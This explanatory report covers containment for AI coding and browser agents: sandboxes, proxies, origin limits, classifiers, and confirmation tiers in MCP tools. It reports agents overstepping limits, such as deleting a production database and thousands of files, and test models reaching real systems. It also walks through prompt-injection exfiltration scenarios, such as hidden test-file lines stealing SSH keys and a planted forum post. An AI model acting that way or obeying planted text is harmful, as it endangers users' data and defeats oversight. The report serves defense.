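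A rule applied before the command ran would have depended only on its text, which is a request to run some tests. The sandbox restricts the program as it runs, so its limits still apply if a command, as Anthropic puts it, "does more than its name suggests".

By default, the tests can create, change and delete files only in the folder where the developer started Claude Code (the working directory) and its subfolders. The hidden lines therefore can't alter a system program or the settings file the shell loads at startup. But a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole disk, including SSH keys and the file where developers keep their Amazon cloud credentials, so the hidden lines find the key and read it.

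They then try to send it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced the sandbox, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. The socket leads to a proxy, a program that passes on network traffic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and compares the requested server's name with a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the stranger's domain. If the developer refuses, the key stays on the computer. A sandboxed command can't add the domain itself, because it can't edit Claude Code's settings files.

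### Why file limits and network limits need each other

In the example, only the network limit kept the key safe. The hidden lines just had to read the key and send it, so the file limits alone would have done little to stop them.

The network limit would also fail without the file limits, because the hidden lines could add a command to the shell's startup file. The next time the developer opened a terminal window, the shell would run that command outside the sandbox, with full internet access. Anthropic gives both arguments in its launch post and current documentation.

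Exceptions can reopen either route. A developer may let commands write to a second folder because some tool needs it. If the folder holds programs that other software runs, a sandboxed command could replace one of them. Anthropic warns that access to the control socket of Docker, a program for running containers, effectively grants access to the whole host computer, though it looks like permission to use one local service. Credentials can also reach a command through environment variables, which are named values that programs pass to the programs they start. By default, sandboxed commands inherit these variables, including any passwords or tokens in them. An optional setting in Claude Code removes the credentials for Anthropic and for cloud providers.

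Under Claude Code's default limits, the agent at PocketOS could probably still have found the token it used, because the token was in a readable file. To send the deletion request, it would have needed a connection to Railway. If nobody had approved Railway's domain, Claude Code would have prompted the developer about the domain, but not about the deletion. A developer who works with Railway every day might have approved the domain weeks earlier. The proxy would then have passed the request on, because it checks only the server's name and cannot read encrypted traffic.

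### When a command runs outside

Some programs, such as Docker, do not work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list commands that always run outside it. When another command fails because of the sandbox, the model may propose to rerun it outside the sandbox, which requires the user's approval. A stricter setting removes this option.

The sandbox may also fail to start, for example because a Linux computer lacks bubblewrap. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. This makes it fail-open, which means it proceeds when a safeguard cannot run. The permission rules still apply, so Claude Code may still ask the user to approve a command, but an approved command has the full rights of the user's account. One setting makes Claude Code fail-closed, so that it refuses to start without a working sandbox. Companies can impose this setting on all their developers,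 but they can't stop a developer from adding programs to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, because Anthropic provides no way to lock that list.

Codex is stricter here. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that Codex refuses to run a command on a Mac if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, Codex refuses some combinations of rules that the available sandbox can't apply.

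### Codex

Codex uses much the same machinery as Claude Code. It relies on Seatbelt on a Mac, and on Linux it combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen kinds of request from a program. The two tools differ more in their defaults. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that commands start with no network access. The hidden lines in the test file would therefore be unable to connect to the network.

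Network access is off by default. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on a second setting, which sends traffic through a proxy with domain rules. The proxy blocks all outside servers except those the developer lists. It also blocks addresses on the developer's own computer and on private networks unless the developer allows them. The proxy looks up the address for each domain name and blocks names that lead to private addresses. OpenAI calls this check best-effort and recommends adding lower-level controls if an attacker might manipulate the lookup.

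Codex also protects a few folders inside the workspace, the area where commands may write. One is the .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. This folder can also hold scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before it saves a new version. If a sandboxed command could add a script there, Git might later run it outside the sandbox. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so saving a version has to happen outside the sandbox. When several working copies share one Git folder, Claude Code lets commands write to that folder and save versions, but not change the scripts or the configuration.

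On Windows, OpenAI had to build the sandbox itself. Its first prototype, which Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, used environment variables to point common tools at an address where nothing answers. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but a program could ignore the variables, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". In the present version, commands run under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account, whichever program sends it. Creating the account and the firewall rule requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had tried to avoid in the prototype.

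Windows does not normally let one user read another's profile folder, so the separate account could have kept much of the developer's personal data away from the agent. But OpenAI gave the account permission to read the folder, because Codex is supposed to read whatever the developer can. This deliberate choice favours convenience and leaves the network limit to protect the developer's secrets.

### A stricter design with Landlock

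In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) were training a model to work through a shell and needed a safe place to run the many commands it produced. Their launcher first gives each command its own network namespace, a separate view of the network with no outside connection. The new process then blocks itself from gaining further privileges and loads rules for Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a process and its descendants can use, before starting the model's command.

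Su and Wen define the limits formally. Let P be the command and every program it starts, W the folder for the current task, R a fixed set of system folders, and T a time limit.

- writes(P) ⊆ W, so the command can change files only in the task folder.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, so it can read only the task folder and the listed system folders.
- net(P) = ∅, so it can open no connection to the outside.
- time(P) ≤ T, so a separate watchdog stops the command and everything it started when the time is up. In the experiments, T was ten seconds.

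Claude Code and Codex leave out the second limit by default. The developer's SSH key would be in neither W nor R, so the hidden lines could not read it. None of the four limits prevents a command from deleting everything in W, so a filter also rejects commands that match known patterns for deleting whole folder trees or endlessly multiplying processes.

| | Claude Code's Bash sandbox | Codex's default mode | Su and Wen |
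|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After the user turns it on | Automatically | To every command |
| Files a command can change | The working directory | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected folders | The task folder |
| Files a command can read | Nearly all | Nearly all | The task folder and fixed system folders |
| Network | Domains the user has approved | None until the user allows it | None |

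Su and Wen could set such strict limits because their tasks were small. In their main collection of 1,624 tasks, the model looks things up or edits files in folders that typically hold three files. An agent doing ordinary software work often has to download a library or send changes to a shared repository, and this sandbox would block both.

Users of Claude Code and Codex can still restrict which files a sandboxed command can read. Claude Code users can add a rule that blocks reads in the home folder except within the project. For Codex, OpenAI provides a sample profile that blocks reads across the whole disk except in the workspace and the folders that common tools need. Programs that log in with a key from the home folder then stop working inside the sandbox, which may be why neither company made this the default.

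### Which tools are inside the boundary

These limits apply to shell commands, but a coding agent usually has other tools. In Claude Code, the tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules but do not run in the Bash sandbox. Its MCP servers run directly on the host computer, as do its hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain points in a session. Codex's sandbox likewise covers local commands, while MCP servers and browser tools have separate controls.

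The Bash sandbox contains the agent's shell commands, but JavaScript sent to Playwright's MCP server through browser_run_code_unsafe runs outside it. A developer who turns on the sandbox and connects that server might therefore wrongly believe that all of the agent's code is contained.

To close this gap, the developer can put the whole agent inside a boundary. Anthropic compares several ways to do so:

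| Method | Inside the boundary | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bash sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | File tools, MCP servers and hooks stay on the host |
| Sandbox runtime | All of Claude Code, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks | Still a test version, and the user has to configure it |
| Container | All of Claude Code, in a separate file system | Shares the host's kernel |
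| Virtual machine | All of Claude Code, with its own kernel | The user has to set up a second system |
| Cloud session | All of Claude Code, on a virtual machine that Anthropic runs | Needs a subscription, and the work happens off the user's computer |

The sandbox runtime applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to an entire program. It can also wrap a single MCP server, which would suit the Playwright case. When the runtime wraps Claude Code itself, the user has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration folder and contact Anthropic's servers. The first permission is risky because a session that can change this configuration could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without any sandbox the next time the user opens Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises users to block the relevant paths.

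A container packages a program with its own files and network settings, but still uses the host's kernel. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. But OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the credentials for Codex.

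A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its kernel. An attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel has still not reached the host's kernel, so Anthropic considers this the strongest separation. But a virtual machine also separates the agent from the developer's tools. Wiesen rejected the disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows because Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the programs already installed there. The Home edition of Windows also doesn't include it.

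A virtual machine does little to protect a secret that someone puts inside it. An agent in a virtual machine with an account-wide Railway token and an open connection to Railway could delete a production database as easily as the agent at PocketOS did. Anthropic and OpenAI address this in their cloud services by keeping secrets away from the agent. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's token for GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The agent receives a credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes to the agreed branch, and then adds the real token. OpenAI runs each Codex cloud task in a container, in two phases. Secrets and network access are available during setup, when programs install the libraries the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent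 starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

### Fewer permission prompts

When Anthropic introduced the Bash sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The launch post doesn't include the number of people or sessions covered, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figure.

The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A large drop would be expected from the design alone, because in one of the sandbox's two modes Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking. Users who see too many prompts tend to approve them without looking, so fewer prompts may still improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully. But this gain depends on the sandbox blocking the harm that users would have caught at the missing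 prompts, which the figure doesn't measure.

The launch post also claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" and could not steal the user's SSH keys. Anthropic's current documentation says instead that the sandbox reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary". It also confirms that sandboxed commands can read SSH keys by default, so the keys are protected from theft only as long as the network limit holds.

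### What a working sandbox still allows

Even if every part of the sandbox works, data can leave through a domain the user has allowed. Many coding tasks require GitHub, for example, but an attacker can open an account there too. If the hidden lines in the test file sent the SSH key to a GitHub repository, the proxy would pass the data on because the domain is permitted. Anthropic therefore warns against allowing such broad domains. It adds that code in the sandbox might reach servers outside the allowed list by disguising the destination, because the proxy relies on the server name that the program gives.

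Companies can replace Anthropic's proxy with their own, which decrypts and inspects the traffic. That makes traffic harder to disguise, but the proxy still has to distinguish a stolen key from the code that developers routinely upload. OpenAI likewise points out that a domain rule controls where traffic may go but does not establish that the destination is trustworthy. The user can only keep the list of allowed domains short and, where possible, keep secrets where sandboxed commands can't read them.

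The host is designed to send the user's requests and the files that Claude reads to Anthropic or another model provider, with or without a sandbox. If Claude reads a confidential file, the provider receives its text.

The other remaining risk is to the project itself. A coding agent has to be able to change the project, so the sandbox lets it alter or delete any ordinary file there. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 files, and if they were inside its working directory, the default sandbox would have allowed it. Version control and backups help recover from such losses, and Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control.

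A subtle change can do more harm than a deletion. Planted text might lead the agent to add a line to a build script, an ordinary project file. The line does nothing until the developer later runs the build in a normal terminal, outside the sandbox, which gives the line access to the developer's files and logins. OpenAI therefore tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive. Anthropic recommends reviewing every writable path after the agent has worked unattended. Both precautions depend on a person noticing one bad line among many good ones, as the user of Valente's agent Ark had to do before approving a patch.

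### Checking that the boundary exists

A sandbox may also be weaker than its users believe, and two reports from 2026 describe serious cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in July, OpenAI models that were meant to be isolated from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations reached parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations from test machines that were meant to have no internet access.

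Both incidents happened in test environments with reduced safeguards, so they don't indicate how often the sandboxes in Claude Code or Codex fail. Still, two expert companies wrongly believed the environments were isolated. In Anthropic's case the cause was a misconfiguration, and the company writes that carefully checking every path to the internet before the evaluations would have helped reveal it.

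Ordinary users can make similar mistakes. A developer who overlooks the warning about a missing Linux package may think that Claude Code's commands run in a sandbox when they do not. The sandbox runtime starts with strict built-in limits if its settings file doesn't exist, so Anthropic tells users that starting without errors doesn't prove their own settings loaded.

Both products make it easy to check parts of the sandbox. Claude Code has a panel that lists missing components and shows the current settings, and Codex has a command that runs any other command inside its sandbox. A developer can use that command to try to create a harmless file outside the workspace and to contact a server that should be out of reach. If either attempt succeeds, the sandbox allows more than the developer thought, but if both fail, many other paths remain untested. A company that needs more assurance can route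 the traffic through its own proxy and log every request.

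## What contains code that runs inside a logged-in browser?

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex protect the computer that runs a command, but code inside a web page does most of its damage elsewhere. In the support-page example, the customers' details came from the website's servers, which accepted the employee's login. At the operating-system level, the theft looks like a browser connecting to a site the employee uses all day. The browser's own sandbox for page code doesn't prevent the theft either, because that code can still use the login.

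A proxy around the whole browser that allowed connections only to the support site would stop the function from sending the details straight to a stranger's server. The function could still delete records or change an account, because the agent needs the connection to the site to do its job. Containment therefore has to limit the logins the browser holds, the sites the agent may use, the actions it may take without approval, or its ability to run code at all.

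### Trust zones

In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a model of how data moves through an agentic browser, meaning a browser with an AI agent built in. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser and its surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state;
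- third-party servers, usually those of the company that runs the model;
- browsing origins, meaning the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data;
- the external network, which includes attackers' websites and documents.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones. Trail of Bits names four paths that cause trouble.

| Path | What moves | Tools that open it |
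|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text into the conversation | Fetching a web page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN | Private data from the user's websites into the conversation | Reading a logged-in service, searching the browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation into the user's websites or history | Logging the user in, adding to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation to the outside | Making any web request, interacting with a page |

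INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT match the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN covers a different kind of harm. In one of the firm's tests, planted text made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then have entered private information. CTX_OUT was hard to block. The testers got data out even when the agent had no unrestricted tool for web requests, because a search query or the name of a website can also carry information.

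An evaluate endpoint opens all four paths in the table, each of which begins or ends in the conversation. It also opens a path that isn't in the table, in which a function collects data inside the page and sends it away without any of it passing through the conversation. A safeguard that inspects only the text the language model reads would miss the stolen data, although another safeguard could still inspect the function.

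### A profile without logins

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This blocks CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN. Planted text can still reach the model and make it send out whatever the user typed into the conversation, but it can't access the user's accounts. The agent also can't do anything that needs a login, which is much of what people want from it.

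OpenAI offers both arrangements. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that keeps its own cookies and logins, separate from the user's Chrome profile. *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that works in the existing profile, with its signed-in sessions, and advises using the in-app browser first for public pages. The separation may protect less over time, because the built-in browser supports sign-in, autofill and password management and may hold as many logins as Chrome after a few months. Users can clear these logins in the settings.

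Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, uses the logins the user already has. Anthropic's August 2026 launch announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, presents this as the way to reach internal dashboards and vendor portals that have no other connection to Claude. But Anthropic's safety guidance, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards contain. It also recommends a separate profile without banking, healthcare or government accounts.

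All of these boundaries also depend on an up-to-date browser. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security patches. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes an attack, since fixed, that bypassed Safari's same-origin policy.

### Limits on the sites an agent may use

An agent in a logged-in browser can bypass the same-origin policy because it can read two sites and copy text from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February and found that in several of them the policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a complete theft on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome (as the extension was then called) and Perplexity's Comet met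 the preconditions for the attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete theft on those three.

Google has designed the most detailed limit on which sites an agent can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to each task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the cooking site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable, so the agent could pass data only to the shop. Chrome would not show the model content from any other origin, such as an advertisement embedded in the recipe page. The gating function receives no web content, so planted text cannot influence it directly. Because a web address can carry stolen data, Chrome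 also restricts model-written addresses to known public ones.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. In Google's August update, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still describes limiting the agent to task-relevant origins but doesn't say whether Chrome now tracks both sets. He adds that an agent can't access data that the employee using it isn't authorised to see. That prevents the agent from gaining new rights, but an attacker who steers it can still misuse all the employee's rights.

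OpenAI and Anthropic leave more of the choice to users and administrators. By default, Codex asks before using a new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. A separate setting turns these questions off. Companies can restrict Claude in Chrome to a list of approved sites.

Another approach is to track the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. When the model combines or rewrites the data, the labels carry over to the result. Let L be the set of labels on a piece of text and o(w) the origin of the page w where the agent wants to write it. SOPGuard lets the agent write without asking only if

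L ⊆ {o(w)}.

Otherwise it holds the action until the user approves. On the team's own benchmark, which pairs ten categories of source page with five categories of destination, existing browsers leaked data between origins even when nobody attacked them. For example, an agent might summarise a page together with another site's embedded content, then type the summary into a form on the page. SOPGuard cut the violation rate to zero, slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, and caused no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. This shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers in the benchmark, but not whether users would refuse the harmful ones when asked.

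Both designs control what the agent reads, clicks and types, but a function running in a page can send its own requests. An agent with an evaluate endpoint therefore also needs the browser or the network to restrict where the page's scripts can connect.

### One planted request in three profiles

Suppose a company keeps its public help forum and its private customer records on the same website. An outsider posts a complaint in the forum that also instructs any AI reading it to collect the customers' details and the user's recent emails and send both to an outside address. An employee asks a browser agent to summarise the thread. The agent can open pages, click, type and use browser_evaluate. In each case the model follows the planted text and nobody has to approve its actions.

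| | Empty profile | Logged in, agent limited to the company's site | Logged in, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | The agent reaches a login page | Exposed | Exposed |
| Emails | The agent reaches a login page | Out of reach | Exposed |
| Other damage | Leak of what the employee typed into the conversation | Changes to anything the employee can edit on the site | Changes to anything in any logged-in account |

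In the unrestricted profile, a function running in the forum page can't read the webmail, but the agent can open the webmail in a second tab and run another function there. Each function reads only its own page, so the same-origin policy doesn't block either one.

The result in the middle column depends on what "limited" means. If the limit covers only the pages the agent opens, the function can still send the customers' details to the outsider's server. If the browser blocks every connection to other sites, the function can't send the details there directly, but the agent can still post them as a reply in the forum, where the outsider will read them.

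Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule with the same gap. The browser would record the origin of every page and file the tools load into the conversation. With no origin on record, the agent could make requests freely. With one, it could contact only that origin, and with two or more it could make no requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model. After reading the forum, the agent could not open the webmail or contact the outside address, but it could still post the reply. The firm had found a similar weakness on Instagram, where a malicious message led the agent to collect contact names or message snippets, which it could return to the sender in the same chat. The rule would also block ordinary work, since an agent comparing prices could not open a second shop's site after reading the first.

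Making the company's site read-only would prevent the forum reply if the agent had only narrow tools. But with browser_evaluate, the agent could run a function that posts the reply without clicking or typing.

### Confirmations and automatic checks

Companies also make their agents stop before certain actions. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, because some of these checks depend on a model recognising the action. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before it shares personal information, buys something, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message.

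Anthropic has moved from asking users for approval towards automatic checks. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the first, the user approves each action. In the second, the default in the newer side panel, a classifier (a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones) reviews each action and lets it run, blocks it or asks the user. The third has neither approvals nor automatic checks. The guide also lists actions that Claude may never take, such as making purchases and permanently deleting files. "Completing instructions from emails or web content" is on the list too, but a successful prompt injection makes a model do exactly that, so at least part of the list must describe intended behaviour that no hard limit enforces.

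Google's automatic check is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action and no web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly through a page. This works well for clicks, which take few words to describe. A proposed function is harder to describe safely because the first model wrote it after reading the page, so it may contain text that the attacker supplied. The critic needs the full code to judge what it will do, but seeing the full code would expose the critic to any such text.

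### An agent without the code tool

OpenAI once barred its Atlas agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, according to its October 2025 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on Atlas worked despite this limit because it only needed the agent to read and type. Their test page embedded content from another site, and the agent included that content in a summary and typed it into a form on the page. Still, an agent that can't run code can't request thousands of records in one call, and a user who is watching has some chance of noticing a strange click. The researchers particularly caution against Claude for Chrome because, as a browser extension, it can insert JavaScript into pages.

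The Atlas limit is now mostly obsolete. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day and moved its functions to ChatGPT and Codex, where the agent can download files. OpenAI's page on the Codex extension doesn't repeat the ban on running code. The extension may request access to Chrome's page debugger, which lets software run JavaScript in a page. *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026) lists inspections with the browser's developer tools among the extension's uses. The permission alone doesn't prove that the model can run arbitrary functions, but the old limit may no longer apply.

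### How often do planted instructions succeed?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browser agents. In August 2025, it tested its extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. New safeguards cut this to 11.2%. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could judge the risks.

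The system card for Claude Opus 5, a report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, describes a harder test. Professional attackers supplied the planted text for 129 browser environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company chose environments in which the model would always see the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the attack worked. It tested each model alone and with auto mode, which combines probes that check incoming content for planted instructions with a classifier that checks outgoing actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking.

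| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

For Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the safeguards outside the model provided nearly all the containment. Users who skip all approvals give up the check on actions. The table omits a configuration that Anthropic says some Cowork users have, with the probes but no action classifier.

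These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models and the safeguards. Results also depend on the test and the number of attempts. According to the August 2026 announcement, no attack on Anthropic's original browser test succeeded against Opus 5, even without safeguards, so the company retired it. On the newer test, 3.8% of attacks that reached the model succeeded. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface in a test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

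The announcement also gives results for an older model, Opus 4.5, on the newer test, which allows a fairer comparison over time. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the probes available in November 2025. With current probes and the action classifier, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another recent model, Fable 5. The improvement seems real, although Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

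Comparisons between companies are harder because, as VentureBeat noted, other developers do not break down their injection results by type of environment as Anthropic does. Anthropic reports that, on an injection benchmark that isn't specific to browsers, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the table. But even if the 129 environments were a random sample of possible attacks, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of environments, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for the cases that a test left out, rather than sampling at random.

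The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a class of vulnerability that affected five agentic browsers and was disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. In Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox led to the theft of Gmail data and the sharing of the victim's Google Drive. One demonstration is not enough to establish a success rate, and its set-up may have differed from Anthropic's tests. The attack depended on the victim's Google login, which an empty browser profile would not have contained.

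## Is a person asked before a destructive call?

Chrome's agent and ChatGPT can each pause before a purchase because its maker built the whole product and chose when it should ask. A tool connected through MCP involves two programs, usually written by different authors. The host can ask the user before it forwards a call, and the server can ask before it acts on the call. MCP requires neither to ask, so each author can assume that the other will do it.

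*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database server in the official public registry of MCP servers. One of its tools deletes an entire database. If the host can pass a confirmation question to the user, the tool asks first; otherwise it deletes the database without asking. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside code editors, doesn't pass such questions on by default, and it doesn't ask before MCP calls either. A user who connects this server to Cline will see no question, even though the server's author wrote a confirmation step.

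### What the host and the server each know

The host is the natural place for a general rule because it handles every call to every server, including servers whose developers never considered confirmation, and it can show the user a prompt directly. But it may have little information about a call beyond the tool's name, description, annotations and arguments. The server has more information about the effect. For example, a database server could count the rows that a deletion would remove and include the number in a confirmation prompt. But the server usually can't reach the user except through the host, and it can't detect whether the host has already shown a prompt.

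Server developers handle this uncertainty differently. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, who skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, has confirmation rules, but by default they let the call proceed if the host can't relay the question to the user. Many developers build host applications with a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made parts for agents. The SDK makers leave approval to the application's developer, who may expect the server to handle it.

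### How a server asks through the host

In MCP, a server's question to the user is called an elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the exchange, which takes four steps:

1. The host sends the tool call with a list of its own capabilities. The list includes elicitation if the host can show questions to the user.
2. Instead of a result, the server returns a message and a short form.
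3. The host shows both to the user, along with the name of the server. The user can accept, decline or dismiss the question.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's response, and the server acts on it.

The form can contain only simple fields, such as text, numbers and choices from a list. If a server needs a password or payment details, it must send the user to a web page instead, so that the host never receives them. A server can use elicitation to ask permission to delete something, but the maintainers designed it to gather any missing information, and their simplest example asks for a GitHub username.

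A server must not send a type of question that the host has not declared. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library describes checking for this declaration before every question. If the declaration is missing, the server has to decide on the call without asking the person. The specification requires the server to "handle" a host that fails to process the question, but doesn't state whether it should carry out the deletion (fail open) or refuse (fail closed).

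*Approvals and safety* describes a server from Harness, a company that makes tools for releasing software. The server is fail-closed, meaning that its create, update, delete and execute tools stop when it can't get a confirmation. It also has a mode that approves operations automatically according to their risk.

### Five tiers of confirmation

Yao and colleagues assume that the server and the host are honest, but the model may call a tool the user didn't want, either because of planted text or because it misread the task. A confirmation therefore counts only if the decision comes from outside the model. They call a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition covers both broad execution tools and narrow ones, such as a tool that deletes a single contact, and the paper gives no separate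 figures for the two kinds.

The researchers sort destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does by default. The last column gives each tier's estimated share of all destructive tools, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Tier | What the server does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks nor marks the tool as destructive | A delete_file tool that removes the file at once | 70% (43–88) |
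| T1 | Sets destructiveHint to true, but never asks | A delete_contact tool with that annotation | 20% (6–44) |
| T2 | Requires something the model can supply itself | A tool that refuses until the call includes a confirmation flag | 8.9% (4–16) |
| T3 | Asks if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | The tool that deletes a whole database | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | A tool that returns an error and deletes nothing if it can't ask | 0.5% |

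The paper's main estimate for servers, which combines T0 and T1, is that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82–95). Adding T2 raises the share to about 99%. A T2 tool first returns a refusal or a preview, which can help a model catch its own mistake. But the model can still go ahead with a deletion by repeating the call with the flag set, possibly without the user seeing either call.

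### Where the 90% comes from

Of the 29,242 GitHub repositories listed in the registry, 17,554 were suitable because they were public, not archived, not copies of other projects, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity, and 800 others at random. They read the code without running it. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because a tool's name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send". It also gave each one a provisional tier.

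The researchers set aside 100 tools that they had used to develop the program, then drew 366 others for closer reading. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classed 269 of the tools as destructive.

The estimate then corrects for the unequal sampling. The share of tier t among the flagged destructive tools is

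p(t) = Σ w(c) · [N(c) / n(c)] · d(c, t) ÷ Σ w(c) · [N(c) / n(c)] · d(c).

Here c is a group of tools with the same provisional tier and from the same part of the sample (the popular 200 or the random 800). N(c) is the number of flagged tools in the group, n(c) is the number of those the models labelled, d(c) is the number of labelled tools that were destructive, and d(c, t) is the number of those destructive tools in tier t. The weight w(c) is the number of repositories each sampled repository represents, which is 1 for the popular 200 and 17,354 ÷ 800, or about 21.7, for the random 800.

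A labelled tool with provisional tier T0 therefore represents about 7 tools if it comes from a popular repository and about 123 if it comes from a random one. Little-known servers dominate the result. The result describes the tools in the registry, which may differ from the tools people use.

The rule-based program also missed most destructive tools. The two models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged 54. None of the 265 it missed asked the user through elicitation or another channel. The researchers added these tools to the estimate, so the 90% depends heavily on those 40 repositories. Leaving out any one of the 17 repositories with missed tools keeps the figure between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, as the wide intervals in the table show.

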